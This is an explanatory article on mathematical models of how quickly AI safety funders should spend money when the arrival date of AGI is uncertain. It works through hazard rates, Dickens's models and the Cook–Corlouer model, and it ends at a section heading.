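# How fast should AI safety funders spend when the date of AGI is uncertain? The formal models

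## What question do these models answer, and what goes into them?

A philanthropist has a fixed pot of money and wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do, to go well. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Each year the philanthropist can spend part of the pot on safety research and related work, or leave it invested and have more to spend later. Since 2020 a handful of people, most of them connected with effective altruism (a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with money and time), have built mathematical models of this choice. The inputs are a probability for each possible arrival date and a few other numbers. The output is a schedule of how much to spend each year until AGI arrives.

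In most of these models, AGI is a deadline. Research done by then helps, but unspent money does little or nothing. Some versions include a short warning period, called a "fire alarm", in which the funder can spend some of the remaining money.

### The trade-off

For example, suppose a funder has $100 million, earns 8.5% a year on investments, and thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. If the funder spends nothing for ten years, the money grows to $226 million, but there is a 50% chance that AGI has already arrived and the money is too late. Each plan's score is the expected amount of research available when AGI arrives, scaled so that spending everything today scores 100. If every dollar buys the same amount of research, waiting ten years scores 113, half of 226, which is slightly better than spending everything today.

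Dollars probably don't all buy the same amount, though, because once a field has absorbed enough money in a year, extra grants go to weaker projects. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the most detailed of the models, Cook and Corlouer (2022) assume that returns fall off quite steeply. Under that assumption, waiting ten years in the same example scores only 64, while spending half the money now and half in ten years scores 133. So it usually makes sense to spread the money out, and the hard part is deciding how much to spend early and how much late.

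Investment returns are one reason to tilt spending towards later years. Another is that a funder who waits will know more about what kind of system needs to be made safe. Cook and Corlouer guess that if AGI does not come until 2050, between 1% and 30% of the safety research on the language models of 2022 will still be useful. The reason to tilt spending towards early years is that AGI may come early, before any later research can be done.

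### The ingredients

The *timeline distribution*, written p(t), is the probability the funder gives to AGI arriving at each future date. The median is the date that splits this probability in half. The early tail is the probability on dates much earlier than the median, and the late tail is the probability on dates much later.

Two more quantities follow from p(t). The *survival probability* S(t) is the chance that AGI has not arrived by time t, so it equals one half at the median. The *hazard rate*, h(t) = p(t)/S(t), is the chance per year that AGI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. Suppose a funder originally put 4% on AGI arriving in the year just after the median. If that year begins without AGI, the funder should now put 8% on it, because half of the original probability has been ruled out. The hazard rate is the risk a funder faces when setting that year's budget.

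The *investment return* r is the yearly growth of unspent money. Its effect dominates over long periods. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to more than $125,000 in a century and to $17 million in two, according to an example in 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’*. The exact rate also matters a lot over the shorter periods relevant to AGI. Cook and Corlouer start at 20% a year, because they treat new donors joining the cause as growth in the funds, and let the rate fall towards 8.5%, roughly the historical return on US shares. Money doubles in a little under four years at 20% and in about eight and a half at 8.5%.

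The *discount rate* d is the yearly rate at which the value of a success falls the later it comes. Even a funder who isn't impatient might discount later success, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could come first and make the safety work pointless, or somebody else could solve the problem. Cook and Corlouer choose 2% a year, which makes a success in 2100 worth 21% of a success in 2022. Even a rate this low can change the answer. In the example above, where every dollar has equal value and the chance of AGI is the same every year, a 2% discount rate lowers the score for waiting ten years from 113 to 93, which makes spending now the better choice.

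A year's progress equals that year's spending raised to the power η, the *returns exponent*. A lower η means returns diminish faster, and at η = 1 they do not diminish at all. Cook and Corlouer use 0.3 for research, so doubling a year's spending multiplies that year's progress by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, and doubling the progress takes about ten times the spending. A low η therefore favours steady spending over concentrating it in a few years.

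The last input is the *success function*, which converts accumulated preparation into a probability that AGI goes well. The simplest version is linear, so each unit of preparation adds the same number of percentage points. Cook and Corlouer use an S-shaped curve. In their middle case, the chance of success is 10% if AGI arrives immediately, and one more unit of preparation would add about 0.9 points. At a 50% chance of success, the same unit adds 2.5 points, and near 90% it adds about 0.9 again. Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, gets a similar shape by assuming that safety requires a fixed but unknown amount of research. The chance of success is then the probability that the total so far is enough.

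### Why a median does not fix a schedule

To produce a spending schedule, these models need both the probability that AGI arrives on each possible date and how much a given resource would achieve if it did. *Forethought*'s research note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* separates these two inputs. People usually state their AGI timelines as a single year, which is not enough to run any of the models, since even a median is only one point on the probability distribution.

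Cook and Corlouer drew on the October 2022 community forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, which put 25% on AGI by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2072. They use a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right-hand side. Two points are enough to fix the curve, and they note that the choice of points changes it. If we count from 2022, the points for 2030 and 2040 give about an 11% chance of AGI within four years, while the points for 2040 and 2072 give 16%. Both curves have their median in 2040, but the second puts about 50% more probability on those first four years, when only immediate spending could help.

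The choice of family matters too. The illustrative table below compares three families, each with a median of ten years. The exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate, as in radioactive decay. In the log-normal, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve (here with a standard deviation of 1). The Pareto distribution's tail thins out very slowly. A Pareto curve normally begins at some minimum waiting time, so this one is shifted to begin today, with S(t) = 10/(10 + t).

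| | Exponential | Log-normal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI within 2 years | 13% | 5% | 17% |
| Chance it takes over 30 years | 12.5% | 14% | 25% |
| Chance it takes over 100 years | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| Hazard rate today | 6.9% | 0% | 10% |
| Hazard rate in year 10 | 6.9% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Hazard rate in year 30 | 6.9% | 5.3% | 2.5% |

The three curves have the same median date for AGI, but they give a funder quite different situations to budget for. On the Pareto curve, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, is highest now and falls with each year that passes without it. On the log-normal curve, that chance starts at zero, peaks at about 8.4% a year around year six, and then slowly declines. On the exponential curve, it stays constant.

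Dickens chose the log-normal because it leaves a real chance that the median is wrong by a factor of ten, which the exponential practically rules out, without the Pareto's very heavy late tail. In his example, a 50% chance of AGI within 30 years and a 95% chance within 300 years imply near-certainty by the year 5000. (He puts it at 99.995%, though the arithmetic gives about 99.95%.) The log-normal's drawback is that its density starts at zero, so it puts little probability on the next few years almost whatever the funder believes. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge this for one of their two models, and say that some weight on the very near term would inevitably raise the initial spending rate.

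### What comes out

Each run produces a curve that gives the spending rate for each year, assuming AGI has not yet arrived. The spending rate is one year's spending as a share of the remaining capital. If the median AGI date is one decade away, for instance, Dickens's schedule is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% a year after that if AGI still has not arrived. Cook and Corlouer plot separate curves for research and for influence over AI developers, then average them by decade. Their totals for the 2020s range from about 5% to 35% a year.

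A rate in this form is easy to misread, because a funder can spend faster and still accumulate capital. If a funder's capital grows at 20% a year and they spend 10% of it at the start of the year, they finish the year with 8% more than they started with.

These models take the total AI safety budget as an input, so they don't determine how much society should spend overall. Cook and Corlouer use $4 billion, their estimate of the capital committed to AI safety in 2022, and consider only how to spread it over time. Dickens notes that a donor who decides that preventing extinction deserves their whole budget should not necessarily spend it all now. The models also don't choose between projects, and they represent the quality of available grants only through a few numbers such as η.

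The questions overlap a little. With an S-shaped success function, Cook and Corlouer find that a funder with $40 billion should spend it at a much higher *rate* than a funder with $400 million, because the richer funder can go directly to the steep part of the curve while the poorer one has to save up to reach it. A shortage of good projects could also make the whole calculation irrelevant. Replying to a reader in 2021, Dickens agreed that if the best rate is above 1% a year and the field cannot absorb more than 1%, knowing the exact figure might not matter. However, he doubted that anyone could be so sure the best rate is above 1%, and he expected the field's capacity to grow.

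### Where the models came from

The mathematics goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 worked out how to divide spending between the present and the future. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, applied this reasoning to donors who care about the future more than their fellow funders do. In the same year Dickens (2020), in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, added the risk of extinction and found that his simple models did not strongly favour giving now or giving later. His 2021 essay added an uncertain date for AGI, and in October 2022 Cook and Corlouer published a far larger model with about 40 adjustable inputs. The argument revived when AI companies began to make prospective donors very rich. In December 2025 Kaufman, in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, urged donors to give sooner, before money from employees of the AI company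 Anthropic arrived and made existing donors' dollars matter less. In July 2026 the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argued for waiting in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from their research institute, Forethought. They would save most philanthropic money for the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress that begins once AI does most AI research. In August the funding platform Manifund replied, in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, that a large donor should give away 30–50% of its budget before the end of 2029, compared with 5% in MacAskill's draft. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said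 they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. AI shares could also lose value before donors spend the money, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, published that November, put the chance of a crash first on his list of questions for funders.

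## How does an uncertain deadline set the best spending rate?

Suppose first that there is no deadline. A philanthropist pays for something that does good in whatever year the money arrives, such as cash for poor households, and wants the largest total benefit over all future years. Dickens worked through this case in *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* (2020), using Ramsey's model in a form he credits to Trammell. With the return r, the discount rate d and the returns exponent η as before, the best plan is to spend the same share of the remaining money every year, forever:

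spending rate = (d − ηr) / (1 − η)

Dickens writes η for what is 1 − η here. With d = 2%, r = 5% and η = 0.3, the spending rate is 0.7% a year. The fund earns much more than it spends, so both the fund and its yearly budget grow by about 4.3% a year.

People who started from this formula tended to recommend saving. Trammell, for example, concluded that patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances, partly because other funders are less patient. In the simplest settings of Trammell (2021), *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, the patient funder spends nothing in the early years.

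In *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, Dickens estimates d by adding up the yearly chances of extinction, of AI making money useless, of confiscation, and of an institution drifting away from its founders' values. He gets 0.5–2.3% a year for an institution. This estimate leaves out changes in the quality of giving opportunities, the term he knows least about, which he guesses could add or subtract as much as ten percentage points.

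Dickens already includes AGI as one risk among several, converting the Metaculus forecast of the time, a 50% chance of AGI by 2043, into a 2.97% chance per year. This treatment is nearly right for a funder of AI safety research, but safety research helps only when AGI arrives, whereas cash transfers help immediately. The yearly chance of AGI may also change a lot over time.

### Adding AGI as a random end date

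The simplest version of the problem has two equations. Capital M grows with investment returns and shrinks with spending x:

M′ = rM − x

Research R accumulates, with diminishing returns to each year's spending:

R′ = x^η

The prime means "rate of change per year". Cook and Corlouer give almost the same system as a simplified special case of their model, but with an S-shaped success function. Here the success function is linear, so the funder wants as much research as possible, on average, when AGI arrives. The discount rate is zero for now.

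The average is ∫ p(t)R(t) dt: the research available at each date, weighted by the probability that AGI arrives then. There is an easier way to write it. A piece of research finished at time t is useful only if AGI arrives after t, and the probability of that is S(t). Adding up all the pieces gives

expected research at arrival = ∫ S(t) x(t)^η dt

Economists have studied this integral for decades to model retirement spending. *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality* (Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury, 2012) reviews Menahem Yaari's 1965 model of a retiree who has savings and doesn't know when they will die. The retiree enjoys a year's spending only if still alive that year, just as the safety funder benefits from a year's research only if AGI hasn't come first. If AGI takes the place of death, the mathematics is identical, so results about retirees carry over to funders.

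To find the best plan, consider moving one dollar from one date to another. At time t, an extra dollar buys ηx^(η−1) of research, which counts with probability S(t). But a dollar that the funder holds back today has grown to e^(rt) dollars by then. If some date offered more expected research per dollar held back today than another date did, the funder could gain by moving money there. In the best plan no such move is left, so

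S(t) · e^(rt) · η x(t)^(η−1) = the same constant at every date

Rearranging for x gives the general solution:

x(t) ∝ [S(t) e^(rt)]^(1/(1−η))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the formula fixes only the shape of the spending schedule. The budget sets the overall level, because the plan has to spend exactly the money available.

S(t) shrinks at the hazard rate h(t) and e^(rt) grows at the rate r, so the growth rate of spending is

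x′/x = (r − h(t)) / (1 − η)

Spending in dollars should therefore rise while the investment return exceeds the hazard rate, and fall once the hazard rate is higher. Suppose the hazard rate is constant, the median time to AGI is seven years, and investments return 5% a year. A dollar invested for a year becomes $1.05, but there is a 9.4% chance that AGI comes first, so it is worth about 95 cents of spending today. The funder should shift money from next year to today until next year's budget is small enough that its last dollar would do enough extra good to offset that loss. At η = 0.3, that happens when next year's budget is about 7% smaller than this year's.

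The power 1/(1 − η) controls how strongly the schedule reacts. At η = 0.3 it equals 1.43, so each percentage point of difference between the investment return and the hazard rate changes the growth rate of spending by 1.43 points. Pensioners are usually much more cautious. In the baseline example of Huang and colleagues, where investment returns and impatience cancel out and only the chance of survival matters, a 65-year-old with $100 spends about $4.61 in the first year and plans to spend $2.18 at age 100, despite a 5% chance of living that long. With the same survival curve, no returns and no discounting, a safety funder with η = 0.3 would set aside only 1.4% of the initial yearly budget for a year in which spending has a 5% chance of still mattering. The retiree has far steeper diminishing returns because being penniless at 100 is very bad, whereas a safety funder with no money left in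 year 35 stops adding to existing research.

### The spending rate under a constant hazard

The general solution needs a hazard rate for every future year. If the hazard is constant, the answer collapses into one line.

First put the discount rate back. When later success counts for less at a rate d, the value of research done at time t falls by h + d a year instead of h, so spending grows at g = (r − h − d)/(1 − η). A stream of spending that starts at x and grows at g forever has a present cost of x/(r − g). Setting this equal to the capital M gives x/M = r − g, or

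spending rate = (h + d − ηr) / (1 − η)

When the date of AGI is uncertain, a funder follows the patient philanthropist's spending rule but adds the hazard rate to the discount rate. Yaari's model of retirees adds their mortality rate in the same way.

A constant hazard is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the median waiting time. The table is an illustration that assumes η = 0.3 and no discount rate. Its rates are for continuous spending, so a funder who sets a budget once a year would use slightly different numbers.

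| | Median 14 years | Median 7 years | Median 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate | 5.0% | 9.9% | 17.3% |
| Spending rate at r = 5% | 4.9% | 12.0% | 22.6% |
| Spending rate at r = 8.5% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 21.1% |
| Spending rate at r = 20% | no best plan | 5.6% | 16.2% |

The hazard rate has the largest effect, and it accounts for much of the difference between saving nearly everything and spending an eighth of it each year. Each additional percentage point of hazard or discount rate adds 1.43 points to the spending rate. At a 5% return, cutting the median time to AGI from 14 years to seven more than doubles the spending rate. The forecast that Dickens used in 2020 had a median of 23 years, which gives a rate of 2.2% on the same assumptions.

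A higher return has two opposing effects on the best spending rate. It gives the funder more income to spend, but it also increases the reward for waiting. *Consumption Under Perfect Foresight and CRRA Utility*, a set of lecture notes from Johns Hopkins University, calls these the income effect and the substitution effect. In the notes' numerical example, household spending has steep enough diminishing returns that the income effect is larger, so a higher return raises the share of wealth that a household with no wages should spend. For any η between 0 and 1, the substitution effect is larger. At η = 0.3, each extra percentage point of return lowers the spending rate by 0.43 points. Plausible returns cover a wide range, and going from 5% to 20% lowers the spending rate by more than six points.

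Suppose two funders follow the same spending rule, each with $100 million and a median estimate of seven years until AGI. The one who earns 5% a year on investments starts by spending $12 million a year. If AGI hasn't come after seven years, that funder has $61 million left and is spending $7.4 million a year. The one who earns 20% starts at $5.6 million a year, about half as much, but after seven years has $275 million and is spending about $15 million a year, twice as much as the first funder.

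A higher η can raise or lower the best spending rate. If returns diminish very steeply (η close to 0), the best rate is h + d, whatever the investments earn. A higher η lets the funder concentrate money in the best years without wasting much of it. Those are the early years if h + d is above r, and the late years if it's below. Cook and Corlouer give a 90% range of 0.1 to 0.6 for the η of research spending. With a median of seven years and a 5% return, increasing η from 0.1 to 0.6 raises the rate from 10.4% to 17.3%. With a 20% return, the rate starts at 8.8% for η = 0.1 and falls until, well before η reaches 0.6, no best plan exists. At η = 1, returns don't diminish, so the funder should spend everything immediately if h + d exceeds r, and otherwise wait. This is why a 2% discount rate could reverse the answer in the earlier $100 million example.

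If the hazard rate of AGI is constant, the rate at which research goes stale reduces what the funder gets for the money but doesn't change the best spending schedule. Cook and Corlouer assume that research loses about 3% of its value a year. As long as AGI hasn't arrived, the expected wait for it stays the same, so delaying research doesn't make it any fresher on average when AGI arrives. With a seven-year median, research done in year one and research done in year ten each lose an average of 23% of their value by then. If the hazard changes over time, the best schedule does depend on how fast research goes stale.

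### When waiting always wins

The table has an empty cell because the formula gives a negative spending rate there. A funder can't spend a negative amount, and spending zero forever achieves nothing.

Starting a plan ten years later can improve it, even though AGI might arrive first. At a 20% return (compounded continuously), the money grows 7.4-fold during the delay, so every yearly budget is 7.4 times as large. With η = 0.3, each budget buys 7.4^0.3, or about 1.82, times as much research. If the median time to AGI is 14 years, there is a 61% chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after ten. Multiplying 1.82 by 0.61 gives 1.11, so the delayed plan is 11% better. The same argument applies to the delayed plan, so under these assumptions another ten-year delay is always an improvement.

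In general, waiting multiplies the research a plan can buy by e^(ηr) each year, and shrinks its value by e^(−(h+d)). A best plan exists only if the second effect is stronger:

h + d > ηr

The Johns Hopkins lecture notes call the household version of this the "return impatience condition" and restate it as a requirement that the growth rate of spending be below the interest rate. If it were higher, every starting level of spending would either be unaffordable or leave some money unspent.

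Between the two extremes, the funder spends something every year but less than the investment income. With η = 0.3 and r = 20%, this happens when h + d is between 6% and 20%. The fund shrinks if h + d is above 20%, and the funder never starts spending if it is below 6%.

"Never start" is not sound advice. In the example, waiting a hundred years makes the plan 2.9 times as good, but only because there is a 0.7% chance that AGI still hasn't arrived, in which case the funder has hundreds of millions of times the original capital. No fund can earn 20% a year for a century, and more research can't keep raising the chance of success proportionally, because that chance can't exceed 100%. When the condition fails, one of the model's simplifications is making its answer unreliable.

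Small changes to the assumptions are often enough to make a best plan exist again. With a discount rate of 2%, the empty cell becomes a spending rate of 1.4%. Lower returns help more. With no discount rate, a best plan exists for median deadlines of up to about 12 years at a 20% return, 27 years at 8.5% and 46 years at 5%.

Those limits depend on the hazard staying constant, though. On the log-normal and Pareto curves, the hazard falls towards zero, so with no discount rate the condition always fails eventually, however short the median is. Money saved for the very distant future then has unlimited expected value. A 2% discount rate doesn't fix this if returns stay at 8.5%, because it is below ηr, which is 2.55%. A model that combines such timelines with these inputs needs something else to keep the expected value finite, such as a success function that levels off or a final date. Cook and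 Corlouer use both, with 2100 as the final date.

### Does the plan change as the years pass?

If a funder follows the plan for five years without seeing AGI and then repeats the calculation, the new answer will be the rest of the old plan, provided nothing else has happened.

Reaching year five without AGI divides the survival probability of every later date by the same number, S(5). The schedule depends only on how those probabilities compare with each other, so the division doesn't change it. The money left is also exactly what the original plan intended, so replanning at year five would produce the rest of the original schedule. Economists call such a plan *time consistent*. *Retirement Spending and Biological Age* (Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury, 2018) gives the condition for time consistency, which is that no new information about future hazard rates arrives along the way.

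The best spending rate can still change over time. For illustration, suppose a funder who earns 5% thinks AGI is equally likely to have a constant hazard with a median of four years or one with a median of 14. With η = 0.3 and no discount rate, the best plan starts by spending about 9.1% of capital a year. After eight years without AGI, the funder should put 73% probability on the 14-year median, and the planned rate has fallen to 6.7%. The funder could have calculated both rates on the first day.

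This also shows why the current hazard rate isn't enough to set the current budget. The plan starts below 12%, the rate for a constant hazard with the same median, because the funder knows the hazard will fall if AGI doesn't come soon. In *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, Dickens found a related problem with discount rates that decline over time. In one version of his model, the best spending rate today was barely above the long-run rate, and in another it was equal to today's discount rate.

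The funder does have to solve the problem again if real news, such as a surprising capability result or a long run of disappointing ones, changes the hazard rates of all future years. If the funder in the example learned for certain which possibility was true, the best rate would jump to 23% or drop to 5%.

Huang and colleagues prove a theorem that bears on whether a funder who expects news should hold money back for it. They compare two retirees with the same survival curve today, only one of whom will receive updates about future mortality and can react to them. That retiree can save more now and spend it quickly if the outlook worsens, or spend more now and cut back if the outlook improves. Which is better depends on how steeply returns diminish, and with logarithmic returns the two effects cancel exactly. With an η between 0 and 1, the safety funder should save more now than if it expected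 no news.

But the effect is small. If the funder in the example expects to learn the truth almost immediately, the best rate while waiting is 8.7% instead of 9.1%, and the difference is smaller if the news is further off. Huang and colleagues also found only minor effects in their retirement examples, though mortality forecasts there are much steadier than AGI forecasts. On these assumptions, a funder has little reason to delay grants while waiting for better forecasts, but it is important to redo the budget once they arrive.

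## What do Michael Dickens's two simple models recommend?

The one-line formula for the spending rate assumes a constant hazard, which few people believe about AGI. Dickens has built two models that allow for other timelines. The 2021 model is a computer optimisation, and the 2026 model is a rule that a donor can almost work out by hand. He treats both as rough. In another essay on the subject, published in his newsletter Philosophical Multicore in October 2026, he wrote that he had been trying to come up with a good model for eight years.

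### The 2021 model

In the model, all donors to AI safety act as one funder. At the start of each decade, for the next two centuries, the funder chooses what share of its money to spend on safety research and keeps the rest invested. If total research spending has reached the required amount by the time AGI arrives, the AGI is friendly. Otherwise, everyone dies. The arrival date and the required amount both follow log-normal distributions. After a friendly AGI arrives, the funder can spend any remaining money on other good things. The welfare from this spending is the logarithm of the remaining capital, so each doubling of that capital adds the same amount of welfare.

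A plan's score is therefore a sum over the decades of three things multiplied together:

P(AGI arrives in that decade) × P(research is sufficient by then) × ln(capital left)

Spending raises the middle term and lowers the last one. The program searches for the twenty shares that make the total as large as possible. Dickens used decades because yearly decisions would have given the optimisation software too many variables. (He later changed a line of the program to cover labour instead of money.)

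| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% |
| 2050, 29 years away at the time | about 3% a year at its peak, and less after 2050 |
| 100 years away | nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The 2050 median came from a review of expert surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Many forecasts are now much earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, for example, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. Of the three cases, the ten-year one is closest to that forecast.

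The yearly rates are approximate. The 3% figure is 30% of the fund per decade, divided by ten. Likewise, 5% a year means spending half the fund in a decade.

The 50 years of spending nothing come from the assumption that the funder can turn any amount of money into research instantly, at the same price, and that research never becomes outdated. The only reason to spend early is then that AGI might come early. A dollar invested at 5% becomes about $11.50 in 50 years, and if the log-normal has a median of 100 years and a standard deviation of 1, there is a 76% chance that AGI hasn't arrived by then. Waiting is clearly better in this case because a dollar held back buys nearly nine times as much research on average. In the two-equation model of the previous section, the first dollar of any year is extremely productive, so the best plan always includes some spending.

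Dickens would have preferred a model in which the risk of extinction continues indefinitely and effort can reduce it. He spent about 200 hours on models like this in 2020 and couldn't solve them. Treating AGI as a single event made the problem solvable, and he then wrote a working program in an hour.

### How much does leftover money matter?

An earlier draft of the model sought only to minimise the chance of extinction and gave no value to money left over after AGI. It recommended spending a much larger share of the budget each decade. With low investment returns and a short timeline, the best plan was to spend a little each decade and then the entire remaining budget at once, usually in the decade when AGI was most likely or shortly before. With high returns or a long timeline, the best plan always left some money unspent.

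This pattern makes sense if returns to research don't diminish (η = 1), since the funder should then wait until the risk of AGI outweighs the investment return and spend everything at once. At a 5% return, the risk outweighs the return when the chance of AGI arriving within the decade exceeds 39%.

William Kiely, commenting on the essay, argued that the draft model was better. If a friendly AGI can handle all later risks to humanity, he wrote, then surviving its arrival secures a future of astronomical value. Leftover capital might help people start settling space slightly sooner, which is trivial by comparison. He would follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule and maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Under the published model, a slightly higher chance of extinction is acceptable if enough money is left afterwards, so in his view it recommends spending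 too little.

How much too little depends on a detail that Dickens doesn't discuss in the essay, the unit of money. Extinction scores zero in this model, but so does survival with one unit of capital left, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Suppose, as an illustration, that AGI will certainly arrive at the end of this decade, that the fund holds $4 billion, and that $4 billion of research has a 50% chance of being enough (with a log-normal standard deviation of 1). A funder who cares only about survival would spend all of it. With the logarithmic term, the answer changes with the unit:

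| Capital measured in | Share of the fund spent | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 94% | 48% |
| Millions of dollars | 85% | 44% |
| Billions of dollars | 49% | 24% |

Nobody would knowingly give up half their chance of survival to keep $2 billion. The choice of unit determines how much leftover money is worth compared with being alive, so a funder using the model should choose the unit deliberately.

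Dickens replied that he had no well-formed view of the world after AGI, and that he had added the leftover term to get a stronger result. If a funder can buy only safety research, it should obviously buy a lot of it. He wanted to know whether shorter timelines still meant faster spending when money had another use, and found that they did. Kiely suggested splitting the money into a fund for AI safety and a fund for everything else, each with its own schedule. Kiely also found it odd that the model allowed spending on other causes only after AGI. Dickens said this restriction kept the problem tractable.

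The reply works for the question Dickens was asking, since shorter timelines speed up spending in both versions, but it doesn't justify the numbers in the first table. He noted that even with a ten-year median, the best rate never exceeded 5% a year. The best rate in the draft was far higher, so that ceiling depends heavily on the leftover term. A funder whose money is already committed to AI safety has little reason to accept it. The case for some leftover value is stronger if AGI doesn't end all serious risks, or if money can still buy important things afterwards. Dickens listed both as open questions.

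### The 2026 averaging rule

By 2026 Dickens wanted to know how much of his own money to give each year. He had put much of his pay from a technology startup into a donor-advised fund (an account for money already committed to charity). *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens 2026) assumes that his money won't matter after the singularity, his word for the event that ends the time for giving. This is essentially Kiely's position.

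If Dickens knew the date of AGI, he would give the same amount every year until then, because early donations can have compounding effects, late donations benefit from better information, and he isn't sure which matters more. The model in the previous section gives the same answer for a different reason. With a known date, no investment return and diminishing returns to each year's spending, equal yearly budgets buy the most research.

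Because the date is uncertain, Dickens plans equal yearly spending up to each possible date, then averages the plans, weighted by probability. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten. The five-year plan is to spend 20% of starting wealth a year, and the ten-year plan is to spend 10%. Averaging them gives 15% a year for the first five years. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, only the ten-year plan still applies, and half of its 10% is 5% a year for the last five.

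For a full timeline distribution, the plan for AGI at date T spends 1/T of starting wealth each year until T. At time t, only the plans for later dates are still running, so

x(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ p(T)/T dT

At t = 0 every plan is running, and the integral is the expected value of 1/T. In the example, that is the average of 1/5 and 1/10, or 15%. If AGI can't arrive within the first year, this is exactly the share of wealth to spend in that year.

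Early dates count for much more than late ones in this average. A 10% chance of AGI in exactly two years adds 5 percentage points to the first year's spending, while a 10% chance of AGI in 40 years adds 0.25 points.

Dickens applied the rule to a median of seven years, using a log-normal curve and a Pareto curve that rules out AGI for the first three years. He reports that in both cases the rule recommends giving around 20% of starting wealth a year at first and less later, with a faster decline on the Pareto curve. The log-normal figure can be reproduced from the expected value of 1/T, which is e^(σ²/2) divided by the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of T. With σ = 0.8, this gives 19.7%.

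The Pareto figure is harder to reproduce. A minimum of three years and a median of seven give a first-year share of 15%. Dickens sets a final year to keep his simulation finite, and excluding later dates raises the result. With a 20-year limit on AGI's arrival, for example, the share is 18%, though the median is then below seven years.

These rates are far higher than those of 2021, only partly because the median is shorter. With σ = 0.8 and a ten-year median, the 2026 averaging rule gives about 14% in the first year, while the 2021 model gives 5% a year for the same median. The 2021 model includes investment returns and a value for leftover money, and the 2026 rule includes neither.

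Leaving out investment returns makes little difference if the returns are ordinary. Dickens usually assumes 5% a year after inflation, and he told a commenter who expected far more from AI investments that 5% would hardly change the result. The general solution from the previous section supports this. With even odds that AGI arrives in five years or in ten, and η = 0.3, adding a 5% return lowers the best initial spending rate from 14.6% to 13.4% of starting wealth.

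### How close is the rule to the best plan?

The best plan depends on how quickly returns diminish, but the averaging rule doesn't include a returns exponent. For the same two dates with no investment return, the survival probability is 1 for the first five years and one half for the next five. Under the general solution, annual spending in the first five years is then 2^(1/(1−η)) times annual spending in the next five. At η = 0.5 this factor is 4, so the best plan spends 16% a year and then 4%. At η = 0.3 it is about 2.7, which gives 14.6% and then 5.4%. The averaging rule's 15% and 5% match the best plan when η is about 0.37.

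The illustrative table below compares some plans at η = 0.3, scored by expected research when AGI arrives.

| Plan | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Expected research (best = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 14.6% a year | 5.4% a year | 100 |
| Averaging rule | 15% | 5% | 99.98 |
| Equal spending for ten years | 10% | 10% | 97.7 |
| Everything in the first five years | 20% | 0% | 80.2 |

In this example, the rule still gets 99.8% of the maximum at η = 0.5. The serious mistake is to plan only for the early date and have no money left for the later one.

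The rule does less well when AGI could come almost immediately. A plan for AGI in three months spends the whole budget in three months, and averaging in many such plans raises early spending. With a constant hazard and a seven-year median, the rule spends 28% of starting wealth in the first year, while the best plan at η = 0.3 spends 13%. The rule still produces only about 2% less expected research than the best plan.

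### Should the donor recalculate every year?

Dickens advises recalculating before each donation, because the donor will have learned something new by then, if only that the singularity hasn't happened yet. As the previous section showed, that fact alone doesn't change the best plan, but it does change the result of the averaging rule, so the rule isn't time-consistent.

The problem doesn't appear in his own example. After five years without AGI, 25% of the money is left and the only remaining date is five years away, so recalculating gives 5% of starting wealth a year, as planned. The two answers differ when there are three equally likely dates, 5, 10 and 20 years away. The original plan is to spend 11.7% of starting wealth a year for five years, then 5% for five years, then 1.7% for ten. After five years without AGI, 41.7% of the money is left and the remaining dates are 5 and 15 years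 away. Recalculating gives 13.3% of what is left per year, which is 5.6% of starting wealth instead of the planned 5%.

This is because the rule in effect puts a third of the money in a separate pot for each date. After five years, the pot for year 10 is half empty and the pot for year 20 is a quarter empty. Recalculating pools the two and divides the total evenly again, which moves money from the later date to the earlier one. At η = 0.5, this happens to be the best use of the remaining money, but at η = 0.3 the donor does better by keeping to the original plan. Either way, the difference is less than half a percent of the remaining expected research.

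Recalculating every year can lead to less research than sticking to the original plan. With the constant hazard and seven-year median from before, every year looks like the first, so the donor spends 28% of the remaining money each year. If AGI hasn't arrived after seven years, about 10% of the money is left, compared with 37% under the best plan. Expected research is about 7.5% below the maximum at η = 0.3, compared with 2% below under the original plan.

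So a donor who uses the averaging rule should recalculate when their forecast changes, not just because a year has passed. Donors who prefer to recalculate every year can use the general solution, which needs only the timeline and an estimate of η.

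## How does the Cook–Corlouer model work, and what does it recommend?

The averaging rule needs only a timeline, but Cook and Corlouer tried to include everything that might affect when to spend. In their model, one funder controls all the money for AI safety and decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI developers. The best plan is the one that makes AGI most likely to go well. Cook and Corlouer estimated that AI safety funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year at the time. The model's best spending rates for the 2020s were higher than that in every main case.

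### Money, research and influence

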